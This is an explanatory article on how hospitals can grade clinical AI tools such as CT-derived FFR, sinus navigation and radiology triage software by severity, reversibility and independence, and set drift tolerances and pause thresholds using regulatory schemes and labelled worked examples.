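# Risk-based escalation thresholds and change control for clinical AI in invasive or irreversible decisions

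## Clinical AI whose errors cannot easily be undone

CT-derived fractional flow reserve (FFR-CT) is a software estimate of how much blood pressure falls across a narrowing in a coronary artery. Cardiologists can measure this drop directly by threading a pressure-sensing wire into the artery, but the software computes it from a CT scan, without the wire. The result is a ratio, where 1.0 means that blood loses no pressure across the narrowing and 0.80 means that it loses a fifth. A value of 0.80 or below counts as positive. According to the 2026 review *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment*, patients above 0.80 can avoid invasive procedures, while a positive result warrants catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a thin tube through an artery in the wrist or groin up to the heart. The next step may be a stent, a mesh tube that props the artery open and normally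 stays there for life.

FFR-CT is one of several clinical AI tools that affect invasive decisions, which lead to entering or physically altering the body, or irreversible ones, where later care cannot undo the harm of a mistake. These categories overlap but are not the same. Most patients recover fully from a needless catheterisation, even though it is invasive. False reassurance involves no incision, but the heart attack that follows can permanently destroy heart muscle. A hospital using such a tool has to decide in advance how far the tool's results may worsen before somebody must respond, and who has the authority to switch it off.

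*Selective FFRCT testing in suspected stable angina in clinical practice* looked back at 375 patients whom doctors at referral hospitals had selected for FFR-CT. After the analysis, 267 avoided invasive angiography, the catheter procedure that images the arteries with dye, and 100 went on to have it. Angiography confirmed obstructive disease in 62 of the 100, and 53 had a stent or other procedure to restore flow. The other 38 had an invasive test that found no obstruction. This is a reasonable record, since more people would probably have had the catheter without the software. *Clinical Impact of CT-Based FFR in Everyday Cardiology* describes FORECAST, a randomised trial of 1,400 patients in which 19% of the group with selective FFR-CT had invasive angiography, compared with 25% under standard care.

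### Tools that inform, prompt or act

Navigation software for sinus surgery is a useful comparison. Sinus surgeons work through the nostrils, close to the eye sockets, the base of the skull and the carotid arteries. The software tracks the tip of the instrument and marks its position on the patient's CT scan, and some versions now include AI. If the mark is a few millimetres off, the surgeon may cut into a structure that the screen shows somewhere else. Injuries have been reported with one such system, and the reports are relevant mainly to how manufacturers control changes to their software.

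Software that prioritizes radiology reading lists is a low-risk comparison. It checks incoming scans for signs of an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves those cases up the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a mistake usually causes a delay. The harm can be greater if the patient with the bleed is the one who waits, and withholding urgent treatment can itself be an irreversible decision.

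The navigation display informs the surgeon by showing a position, and the surgeon performs the procedure. FFR-CT prompts an action because its result falls above or below a threshold for a procedure. *CT-derived Fractional Flow Reserve* reports that the result changed the treatment strategy in 66.9% of cases in the ADVANCE study. The reading-list software acts, in the narrow sense that nobody approves each move up the queue. It is the only one of these tools that acts by itself, but it is also the least dangerous, which is one reason risk-grading schemes include the severity and reversibility of harm as well as independence.

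These labels describe how a manufacturer intends a product to be used, but people do not always use it that way. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* makes this point about European device law, which uses a product's intended purpose to determine whether it informs or drives a clinical decision, although its practical influence depends on how people use it. For example, a cardiologist who refers every patient at or below 0.80 without further review is treating a prompt as something close to a decision.

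### How far present products decide alone

At least on paper, FFR-CT software mostly does not replace the clinician's decision. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale in the United States. Its *De Novo Classification Request for FFRCT V. 1.4* defines this type of software as one that generates results "for use and review by a qualified clinician". When FDA (2025) cleared a new version of the commercial FFR-CT product HeartFlow Analysis, the approved use again required clinicians to weigh the output alongside the patient's history, symptoms, other tests and their own judgement.

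Most FDA-cleared surgical robots work under the surgeon's continuous control. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched FDA databases up to December 2023, found 49 robots and placed each on a scale from Level 1, where the surgeon controls the machine continuously, to Level 5, full autonomy. Forty-two robots (86%) were at Level 1. Four were at Level 2 and could carry out preprogrammed actions for a specific task. Three were at Level 3, where the machine can also generate a plan for the individual patient: one mills bone for joint replacement, one positions needles for prostate biopsy and one harvests hair follicles. None reached Level 4 or 5. At Levels 2 and 3, the surgeon still reviews the automated actions and decides which ones the robot should execute. Machine learning was reported for five robots, two in their FDA submissions and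 three only in their marketing.

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, think this understates how much autonomy medicine has already accepted. Eye-surgery lasers cut the cornea in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters, and implanted defibrillators detect a dangerous rhythm and deliver a shock with no clinician involved. Gumbs and colleagues also put bone-milling robots at Level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues' review puts one at Level 3, so a device's level is evidently open to interpretation. But Gumbs and colleagues concede that the autonomy in their surgical examples is programmed rather than learned. An engineer can state in advance what a programmed sequence will do, whereas the manufacturer of a learned model has to find out by testing it.

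Some AI products make a diagnosis without immediate input from a clinician. *Valuing diagnostic AI* cites an authorised system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, though its diagnosis leads to a referral and not directly to a procedure. With the tools discussed here, a person acts on the output before it affects the patient, and the practical worry is what that person does when the output has become less reliable without anyone noticing.

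### Measuring whether a tool is right

A hospital needs measures of accuracy to show that a tool has become less reliable. The usual starting point is a table that compares the tool's results with a reference standard, which for FFR-CT is the pressure-wire measurement. The 2026 review *FFR-CT* reports a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 82% from DISCOVER-FLOW, an early trial with 103 patients. For 1,000 hypothetical narrowings, of which 400 restrict flow, those percentages give the following counts.

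| | Wire positive (400) | Wire negative (600) |
|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 352 | 108 |
| Software negative | 48 | 492 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the software catches, 352 out of 400. Specificity is the share of harmless narrowings that it correctly clears, 492 out of 600. The flow calculation is worth having because, in the same trial, CT images without it had a sensitivity of 91% but a specificity of only 40%. Positive predictive value (PPV), which matters most for a patient on the way to the catheter laboratory, is the share of positive results that are correct, 352 of the 460 in the top row, or 77%.

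PPV falls when a smaller share of the narrowings tested restrict flow, even if the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 200 of the 1,000 narrowings restrict flow, the same software produces 176 true positives and 144 false ones, and its PPV drops to 55%. *Artificial Intelligence-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve in Routine Clinical Practice* compared lesions whose wire measurement lay close to the cut-off with lesions further away. Sensitivity was about 90% and specificity above 92% in both groups, but PPV was 91.2% for lesions close to the cut-off and 73.6% for those further away. Calculating from the published percentages shows that about 46% of the lesions close to the cut-off were truly positive, compared with about 12% of those further away. A hospital that sees its PPV fall therefore cannot tell from that number alone whether the software has worsened or the patients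 have changed.

Overall figures also don't show where the errors fall. *Emerging quantitative CCTA imaging biomarkers for cardiovascular risk stratification* reports that FFR-CT agreed with the wire in 81.9% of 908 vessels. Agreement was 98% for values above 0.90 but only about 46% for values between 0.70 and 0.80, so the software and the wire disagreed on more than half of the results just low enough to count as positive. *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment* accordingly advises doctors not to treat the cut-off as a rigid yes or no when a result is close to it.

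Calibration is the agreement between a tool's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated tool assigns a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 turn out to have the disease. The table cannot show calibration because it records only whether each case fell above or below the threshold. FFR-CT produces a pressure ratio rather than a probability, so the nearest equivalent is whether its estimates are consistently higher or lower than the wire measurements. If every estimate were 0.03 too low, the software would still rank narrowings in the right order, and a study of ranking alone would not detect the error. But every patient with a true value above 0.80 and up to 0.83 would get a false positive result.

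### Drift, and the limits of approval before sale

An error of that kind can arise from drift, a change over time in patients, equipment, practice or data that can alter a tool's performance even when its software stays the same. FFR-CT software, for example, builds a three-dimensional model of the coronary arteries from CT images and computes the flow through it, so its accuracy depends on how precisely the model matches the real vessels. Calcium in the artery wall tends to look larger on CT than it is, an effect called blooming. If a hospital replaces its scanner and the new one exaggerates calcium slightly more, the modelled channel narrows, the computed ratio falls and more patients cross the threshold for catheterisation. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026), a review of how regulators and hospitals oversee such products, lists the scanner's manufacturer, its detector,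 its reconstruction software and the scanning protocol among the factors that can make FFR-CT performance differ between institutions.

Approval before sale is not enough, because a manufacturer can only test on patients and scanners that already exist. For its 2025 clearance, HeartFlow tested a retrained algorithm for measuring plaque, the fatty and calcified deposits in the artery wall, on scans from 100 patients and broke down the results by scanner type, among other factors. The design was sensible, but it could not measure how the algorithm would perform on a scanner that a hospital installs two years later.

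Many AI devices reach the market without documented prospective testing. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026, 96.2% of them through the 510(k) route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that this route requires a finding that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the submission documents of 717 radiology devices and found prospective testing for 5% of them and testing with a human in the loop for 8%.

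What happens after sale is poorly documented as well. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for empirical work on clinical AI after the development stage and found 18 studies that met their criteria. Only some of those monitored a tool in live use, and radiology dominated. (They did not search regulators' or vendors' own reports systematically, so some monitoring may exist out of sight.)

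### From rating to authority

Responsibility for noticing and correcting drift is split between the manufacturer and the hospital. The manufacturer designs, trains and tests the tool and decides when to change it. HeartFlow, for example, freezes its algorithms and validates them before each release, and the FDA has cleared a plan that lets the company make certain later changes without a new application. The hospital chooses which patients to use the tool on, supplies the scans and finds out in the catheter laboratory whether the results were right. A hospital normally cannot retrain a commercial model, and a manufacturer may never learn what the angiogram showed unless the hospital passes it on. Ardic and Dinc want hospitals to check each tool on their own equipment before it goes live and to monitor it afterwards. They want vendors to supply release notes, test summaries and records that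 make each version traceable.

The hospital first rates the tool's risk and uses that rating to set a tolerance, the range within which a performance measure may move before anyone must respond. It then writes down its triggers, the conditions that oblige a named person to take a stated action. The action can range from a closer look at recent cases, through recalibration, return to an earlier version or temporary suspension, to withdrawal of the tool. Someone must also have the authority to order it. For FFR-CT, the trigger might be a fall in the share of positive results that angiography confirms. The head of cardiac imaging would then have to review the recent positives by a set date, and a named clinician could suspend the software if the review found a real fault.

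Ardic and Dinc argue for "tighter tolerances for tools that directly impact invasive or irreversible decisions", because a small shift in calibration may be acceptable in a tool that only provides information but unacceptable in one that triggers referrals or changes treatment. This is reasonable and seems uncontroversial, but it is one of several lessons they drew from comparing CT, electrocardiogram and ultrasound tools, and they did not test whether hospitals that follow it harm fewer patients. For FFR-CT, they say more tentatively that tolerances "may be narrow", and they sketch a numerical trigger as an example.

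Ardic and Dinc describe their monitoring specification, test protocol and other materials as "conceptual templates rather than validated instruments". They call their article a narrative review and acknowledge that its choice of literature may have introduced selection bias. The article lists two affiliations, Med-International UK Health Agency Ltd. in Leicestershire and the INVAMED Medical Innovation Institute in New York. Judging by their names, neither is a hospital or a university. The article states that the templates promote no commercial product. Ardic and Dinc would like more guidance from regulators on several matters, including the quantitative acceptance thresholds that a hospital would need to apply the principle.

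## Rating a tool by severity, reversibility and independence

A hospital that wants tighter limits for riskier tools first needs a way to decide which tools are riskier. Regulators and standards bodies have published several grading schemes, but they wrote them for manufacturers and for officials who decide what may be sold, so a hospital has to adapt them. The schemes also differ in what they count as risk.

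### What the established schemes take as input

Device manufacturers manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971, which treats risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Engineers often calculate the probability by multiplying P1, the chance that a hazardous situation arises, by P2, the chance that it then leads to harm.

In the earlier table of 1,000 hypothetical narrowings, the FFR-CT software missed 48. If cardiologists catch a quarter of those false negatives from symptoms or other tests, 36 remain, so P1 is 0.036. If 1 in 100 of the remaining misses ends in a heart attack that treatment would have prevented, P2 is 0.01. The probability of harm is then 0.00036, or about 1 in 2,800 for each narrowing tested. On a sample scale in ISO/TR 24971, the companion guide to the standard, this is "probable", a level that runs from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in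 1,000. The guide's sample severity scale puts permanent impairment one step below death.

The manufacturer chooses its own scales and decides which combinations are acceptable, so reversibility affects the rating only if the chosen severity scale mentions it. P2 is the least reliable part of the calculation. The software's error rate comes from trials, but the 1 in 100 above is invented, and real estimates of this kind often rest on little more than expert judgement.

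In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework that sorts medical software into categories from I (lowest) to IV. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays, and the framework leaves out probability.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
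|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

FFR-CT drives clinical management, and stable chest pain is probably a serious rather than critical condition, which puts the software in Category II. An assessor who considers coronary disease critical would put it in Category III. The IMDRF mentions irreversible consequences in its descriptions of serious and non-serious conditions, but it doesn't require assessors to consider separately whether a wrong output could do permanent damage.

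Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa by default. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III, the highest, if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. The rule sets no probability threshold for these harms, and a clinician's review of the output doesn't lower the class.

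### The FDA's two axes

The newest scheme appears in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper FDA published on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not address whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses. It covers only generative AI, meaning models that produce open-ended text or other content. FFR-CT, sinus navigation and reading-list software don't depend on generative AI, so a hospital that rates them with this scheme is using it outside its intended scope.

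One axis describes what the software does and how independently. A legal summary on Mondaq lists its four positions: information that directs no action, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event belongs in the first position, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care belongs in the second. The other axis describes the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The rating depends on both axes, so autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat rates lower than autonomously starting an order for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke.

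The agency looks at substance more than wording when it places a tool on the activity axis. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. FFR-CT is a good example because the software reports only a ratio, but cardiologists know that a value of 0.74 usually leads to invasive angiography.

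The agency is considering placing measurement software higher on the consequences axis, which would affect both FFR-CT and sinus navigation. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that such software can carry significant risk even if it directs no clinical decision, when its users cannot judge for themselves whether the output is right.

Accounts of the FDA's discussion paper differ in ways that would change a tool's rating. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* gives the axes as clinical significance and autonomy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives them as the activity performed and the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. A tool used for a highly significant disease can do little harm when it is wrong, for instance because a second test always follows. That tool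 would rate higher on Katten's axes than on Covington's.

The accounts also disagree about what a position on the grid would mean for a manufacturer. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, writes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the position determines the expected evidence. Covington's lawyers are more cautious, having found no statement of how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring or how the grid relates to the existing US device classes. The unclear relation to device classes matters here because the FDA already regulates FFR-CT, surgical navigation and radiology triage software as Class II, the moderate-risk class, so the class alone gives a hospital no reason to watch one of them more closely than another.

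Irreversibility has no axis of its own and is only implied by "severe". The paper mentions it later, in a list of abilities that manufacturers might test in agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Innolitics reports that the list includes "human checkpoints before irreversible actions". This requirement is sensible, but it would apply only to agentic products, and only after someone had rated the tool.

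### What industry asked the FDA to change

The agency received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a news item from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, model developers and healthcare systems, supported the two axes in its reply of 19 October but said they don't yet give manufacturers or reviewers a consistent basis for placing a device. It asked for objective criteria, with worked examples from different areas of medicine. It also wanted the criteria to count both the harm of sending people to care they don't need and the harm of failing to send those who do need it.

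The Chamber also worried that if a small difference in how someone describes a product leads to a much heavier burden, manufacturers will design products to avoid the stricter category instead of to reduce risk. It asked for requirements that rise gradually, and it did not want the grid to become an unofficial classification system. A hospital that writes its own grades could have the same problem, because a department that wants to keep a tool has an incentive to describe it as merely informative.

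The Chamber also asked that the consequences axis reflect the whole path from output to clinical action, including how urgent the case is and whether a qualified person reviews the output. Urgency is a good addition because it affects whether anyone can correct a mistake. Adding the reviewer is more doubtful, since the activity axis already gives credit for professional supervision and the same clinician could lower a tool's rating on both axes.

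### Grading three tools under two schemes

Rule 11 and the FDA's axes are useful together because irreversibility appears only in Rule 11 and independence only in the FDA's axes. The grades below are unofficial and come from applying the published wording to each tool.

FFR-CT supplies information for treatment decisions, so it starts in Class IIa under Rule 11. A false positive can lead to catheterisation, which moves it to Class IIb if catheterisation counts as a surgical intervention. A false negative can leave a narrowing untreated and lead to a fatal heart attack, which moves it to Class III on a literal reading of the rule. On the FDA's axes, its output directs an action, and the consequences are towards the severe end.

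Sinus navigation informs the surgeon's decision about where to cut. A wrong position can lead to blindness or a torn carotid artery, so Rule 11 puts the tool in Class III. European law generally classes software that drives or influences another device together with that device, so the class may depend on how the manufacturer sells it. The tool ranks lowest on the FDA's activity axis, because it only displays a location, but highest on the consequences axis.

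Reading-list software is hard to rate. Rule 11 puts it in Class IIa if the assessor considers ordinary delays, but in Class III if the assessor considers a patient who dies of a brain haemorrhage at the back of the queue. It arguably reaches the highest position on the FDA's activity axis, since it reorders the list without anyone's approval. However, the FDA might not count reordering as a relevant action, as its examples involve diagnoses, prescriptions and treatment orders.

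| | Rule 11, read literally | FDA activity axis | FDA consequences axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFR-CT | III, or IIb if only the catheterisation counts | Information, directs an action | Towards severe |
| Sinus navigation | III | Information, directs no action | Severe |
| Reading-list software | IIa, or III if a delayed haemorrhage counts | Arguably autonomous action | Usually limited, occasionally severe |

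Rule 11 barely separates the three tools, because almost any clinical software may cause death if the assessor imagines a long enough chain of events. The FDA's axes do separate them, but in opposite orders. The reading-list software ranks first for independence and last for consequences. Adding the two ranks could therefore give the same total to a tool that reorders a queue and a tool that guides an instrument past the optic nerve. A hospital should grade tools by consequences first, then adjust the grade for independence.

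### Three questions about reversibility

"Irreversible" covers several separate problems, and a hospital can learn more by asking about each. Can later care repair the harm? Is there time to notice the error before the harm occurs? Does someone make an independent check before the act, meaning one that uses information the tool did not supply?

| | Can later care repair the harm? | Is there time to notice? | Is there an independent check first? |
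|---|---|---|---|
| FFR-CT, false positive | Usually | Days or weeks before catheterisation | Before a stent, if the cardiologist uses a pressure wire |
| FFR-CT, false negative | No, if a heart attack follows | Weeks or months, but nobody may be looking | Often none |
| Sinus navigation, wrong position | Often not, if the instrument enters the eye socket or an artery | Seconds | The surgeon's own view of the anatomy |
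| Reading-list software, urgent scan left low | Usually, but not for some haemorrhages and strokes | Minutes to hours | None before the delay; a radiologist reads the scan later |

FFR-CT needs two rows because its false positives and false negatives rate differently. A single grade for the whole tool would hide that difference, and would probably overlook the false negatives, because the word "invasive" draws attention to patients who have the procedure. The hospital could instead grade each kind of error separately and apply the worse grade to the tool.

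Sinus navigation rates poorly on severity, reversibility and independence, even though it makes no decisions. The surgeon can check the display by looking through the endoscope and touching a known landmark. But this check is least dependable when disease or earlier surgery has distorted the landmarks, which is also when surgeons value navigation most.

No trial appears to have tested whether hospitals that ask these questions harm fewer patients than hospitals that use a simpler grade. The argument for asking them is practical, because each answer helps the hospital identify something it can change. For example, the hospital can add a confirmatory test or require a second look at negative results in patients with worrying symptoms.

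### Cases that strain the ratings

When a diagnostic tool is used several steps before an operation, its manufacturer can reasonably say that other people make the final decision. But the steps in between lower the risk mainly for patients who go on to further testing, and do little for those sent home because of the tool's result. In the earlier study of selective FFR-CT, angiography found no obstruction in 38 of the 100 patients who had it. This gave doctors a reason not to place a stent in those 38, although they had already undergone catheterization. The patients who avoided angiography had no such test.

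Intermediate steps can also be less independent than they look. If a radiologist marks a lesion because the software highlighted it, and a surgeon then operates because the radiologist marked it, the decision to operate rests only on the software's output, even though two doctors were involved.

A missed stroke raises the opposite problem, because the harm comes from delay. Brain tissue dies while the patient waits, but a scheme that looks only at what the tool causes people to do would rate the error as mild. In *Time Is Brain—Quantified*, Saver (2006) estimated that a typical stroke from a blocked large artery destroys 1.9 million neurons a minute without treatment. The FDA is considering how to weigh too little escalation against too much in tools that decide who needs urgent care. Hall Render explains that too little can delay needed care, and too much can cause unnecessary care, anxiety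 and a gradual loss of trust. In stroke, both errors can cause irreversible harm, because clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding in a patient who did not need them.

The low rating for reading-list software therefore depends on how quickly the hospital's radiologists clear the list. If three radiologists clear it every 20 minutes, a patient ranked too low loses little. With one radiologist overnight and a three-hour backlog, the same mistake can delay care until treatment is no longer effective. The hospital has to rate the tool as its own staff use it, and rate it again if staffing or workload changes.

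A mild error can cause as much lasting harm as a serious one if the tool is used much more often. In an invented example, a fault in the reading-list software delays 1% of 60,000 scans a year, and 1 in 300 of those 600 patients suffers lasting harm. FFR-CT makes a serious error in 1% of 400 patients a year, and half of those four suffer lasting harm. Each tool therefore causes lasting harm to two patients a year. The IMDRF categories and Rule 11 do not account for volume. A manufacturer using ISO 14971 can express probability per use, per device or per year, and the choice can make the same fault look rare or common.

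Software tends to repeat the same mistake in every similar patient, whereas a group of doctors will usually make different ones. Volume therefore matters, but it doesn't justify giving the reading list the same grade as sinus navigation. A heavily used tool produces enough cases to reveal a fault quickly, if someone counts the errors. A dangerous tool that the hospital seldom uses may give staff very few cases to learn from before a patient is hurt.

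### Whether a clinician's review justifies a lower rating

Manufacturers often point out that a clinician reviews every output, and regulators give this some weight. Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. One condition, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a professional must be able to independently review the basis for the recommendations. The National Law Review explains that the exclusion does not cover software intended to analyse medical images, so FFR-CT and radiology triage software remain devices however carefully a doctor checks their output.

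The argument for a lower rating assumes that reviewers catch errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, makes them less likely to do so. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

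When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in about 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the most experienced in 46%. Some of those errors would probably have happened without any suggestion, since the categories leave room for judgement. The readers also knew they were in an experiment and no patient was waiting. Even so, the drop is very large, though smaller among the most experienced.

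Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a randomised trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports average diagnostic scores of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the doctors explain the gap.

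Some evidence suggests that review works better than this. In *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, and wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of only 7%. The experts had their own estimates to compare with the AI's, which may explain part of the difference from the mammography study, although the task and the measure also differed.

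Review catches errors, but probably too few to justify a large reduction in the rating. Each level of the sample probability scale in ISO/TR 24971 differs from the next by a factor of ten, so a reviewer would have to stop about 90% of a tool's errors to lower the probability by a full level. In the FFR-CT calculation above, cardiologists caught a quarter of the misses. If they caught 46%, matching the best group in the mammography study, the probability of harm would fall from 3.6 to 2.6 in 10,000, which is still "probable", and the severity of the harm would not change.

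A pressure wire reading should count for more than a clinician's signature because the wire measures the artery directly. A cardiologist who has only the CT images and the software's colour-coded model can spot an obvious failure, such as a wrongly traced vessel, but cannot tell that a ratio of 0.79 should have been 0.83. Before a hospital lowers a tool's rating because clinicians review its output, it should find out what the reviewer can see that the tool did not use, whether the reviewer has time to look at it, and how often local reviewers have correctly overruled the tool.

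## Setting tolerances from the risk rating

A hospital that has graded its tools still has to turn the grades into limits. Ardic and Dinc want tighter tolerances where a tool affects invasive or irreversible decisions, but "tighter" can mean four different things:

- The tool's performance may move less before someone must respond.
- Staff need less evidence of a problem before they act.
- Staff check the tool's performance more often.
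- The first response is stronger, for example a suspension instead of a review of recent cases.

The four conflict when a hospital applies them all to its most dangerous tool. A small deviation takes more cases to distinguish from chance than a large one, so a hospital that permits only a small deviation has to wait longer or act on weaker evidence. Acting on weaker evidence causes more false alarms, and so does checking more often. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a hospital that checks every quarter has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm a year. With monthly checks the chance is 46%, and each check covers only a third as many cases, which makes it less likely to reveal a real fault. If the first response is suspension, each false alarm also takes the tool away from patients who would have benefited from it.

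*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, quantifies part of this conflict. It introduced drift into streams of patient data and varied how far a measure had to move before the monitor raised an alarm. Raising the threshold from four standard deviations to eight cut false alarms more than fivefold. But the monitor detected the drift in 38 runs instead of 41, and in those runs the degraded model had scored about 3,400 patients before the alarm instead of about 1,800. The stricter standard of evidence thus exposed about 1,600 more patients to a faulty model. That may be acceptable for a tool that reorders a reading list, but for a tool that sees 400 patients a year, it would mean another four years of use before the alarm.

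A hospital therefore has to choose each of the four settings separately. The permitted deviation should depend on how much harm the extra errors would do, and the amount of evidence required should depend on how serious the consequences of an error in either direction would be.

### Working back from tolerable harm

The hospital can start by deciding how much extra serious harm it would tolerate from a tool in a year, and call that number H. If the tool's error rate rises by some amount, the number of extra errors is that rise multiplied by N, the number of cases a year. Only some of these errors reach a patient, because clinicians or later tests catch the rest. Call the chance that an error gets through r, and the chance that it then causes serious harm s. The extra harm is the rise × N × r × s, and setting this equal to H gives the tolerance:

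permitted rise in error rate = H / (N × r × s)

In this invented example, a hospital uses FFR-CT on 400 patients a year and will tolerate one extra serious harm every ten years, or 0.1 a year. Half of all errors reach the patient. If 2% of those cause serious harm, the error rate can rise by 0.1 / (400 × 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, which is ten extra errors a year. If 10% cause serious harm, it can rise by 0.5 percentage points, which is two extra errors a year.

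These percentages are shares of all patients tested, so the hospital has to convert them before comparing them with measures such as sensitivity. If 160 of the 400 patients have a narrowing that restricts flow, two extra misses lower a sensitivity of 88% to just under 87%. The hospital may not be able to detect so small a change. False positives and false negatives also need separate tolerances because r and s differ between them.

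Under the formula, a hospital can widen an impractically small tolerance by catching more errors before they reach the patient. Suppose the cardiologists start confirming results with an independent test, and the share of errors that reach the patient falls from 50% to 10%. The 0.5-point tolerance then grows to 2.5 points without any improvement in the software.

A yearly total is awkward when tools differ greatly in volume, because it can let rarely used tools worsen far more than heavily used ones. With H at 0.1, the heavily used reading-list software in the earlier example has a permitted rise of only 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the tighter FFR-CT limit. A sinus navigation system used in 50 operations a year could worsen by 4 points, even if 1 in 20 wrong positions injured someone. The hospital could instead cap the extra risk to each patient. The table compares the two approaches,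 using a cap of 1 in 4,000, which is equivalent to 0.1 harms among 400 patients.

| Invented example | Cases a year | Chance that an error causes serious harm (r × s) | Permitted rise, 0.1 harms a year | Permitted rise, 1 in 4,000 per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFR-CT, s = 0.02 | 400 | 1 in 100 | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| FFR-CT, s = 0.10 | 400 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Sinus navigation | 50 | 1 in 20 | 4 points | 0.5 points |
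| Reading-list software | 60,000 | 1 in 300 | 0.05 points | 7.5 points |

The per-patient cap works for navigation but not for the reading list, where a rise of 7.5 points would delay 4,500 more scans and harm 15 more people a year. Using the smaller of the two limits avoids both problems. The hospital might still allow a busy tool a larger yearly total because it also helps more people, but it should then make that argument openly.

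### How sure to be before pausing

A tolerance fixes how large a deterioration matters. The hospital also has to decide how sure it must be that one has happened. Let p be the probability that the tool has really deteriorated, C the cost of pausing it needlessly, and L the cost of leaving it on when it has deteriorated. Pausing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Leaving the tool on has an expected cost of p × L. Pausing is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

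pause when p is greater than C / (C + L)

If a missed deterioration is four times as harmful as a needless pause, the hospital should pause when the probability of deterioration is above 20%. If it is 99 times as harmful, the hospital should pause when the probability is above 1%.

C and L need the same unit, such as expected serious harms, and C is rarely zero. For instance, while FFR-CT is off, more patients will probably have an unnecessary catheter test. L depends on how long the fault would continue before the next check. A hospital that checks results weekly risks less by waiting than one that checks twice a year, so frequent checks justify a higher threshold for pausing.

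The harm from needless interventions can outweigh the benefit of even a very good monitor. *RESCUE* (2026) examines software that monitors a robot at work and resets it when the task seems to be failing. Even a monitor that detected every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it reset more than about 2% to 3% of the runs that were going to succeed. One actual monitor caught 88% of failures but interrupted 7% of good runs, when the limit for a monitor with that detection rate was about 1%. Robots are a distant analogy for patients, but the arithmetic is similar.

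Hospital committees are used to a different standard, statistical significance. Under the usual convention, a result is significant if an unchanged tool would produce data at least as bad less than 5% of the time. That percentage is not the probability that the tool has deteriorated, and it does not depend on C or L.

The two standards can lead to different decisions, as in this invented example. A tool is normally wrong in 10% of the cases that staff can check. The hospital replaces its scanner, and the physicists think there is a 10% chance that the change has doubled the error rate to 20%. Of the next 20 cases checked, four are wrong. An unchanged tool would make four or more errors 13% of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant, and a committee that requires significance would leave the tool running. But four errors in 20 are 2.4 times as likely if the error rate has doubled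 as if it hasn't, which raises the probability of deterioration from 10% to 21%. That is just enough to justify a pause if leaving a worsened tool running does 4 times as much harm as a needless pause, and far more than enough if it does 99 times as much.

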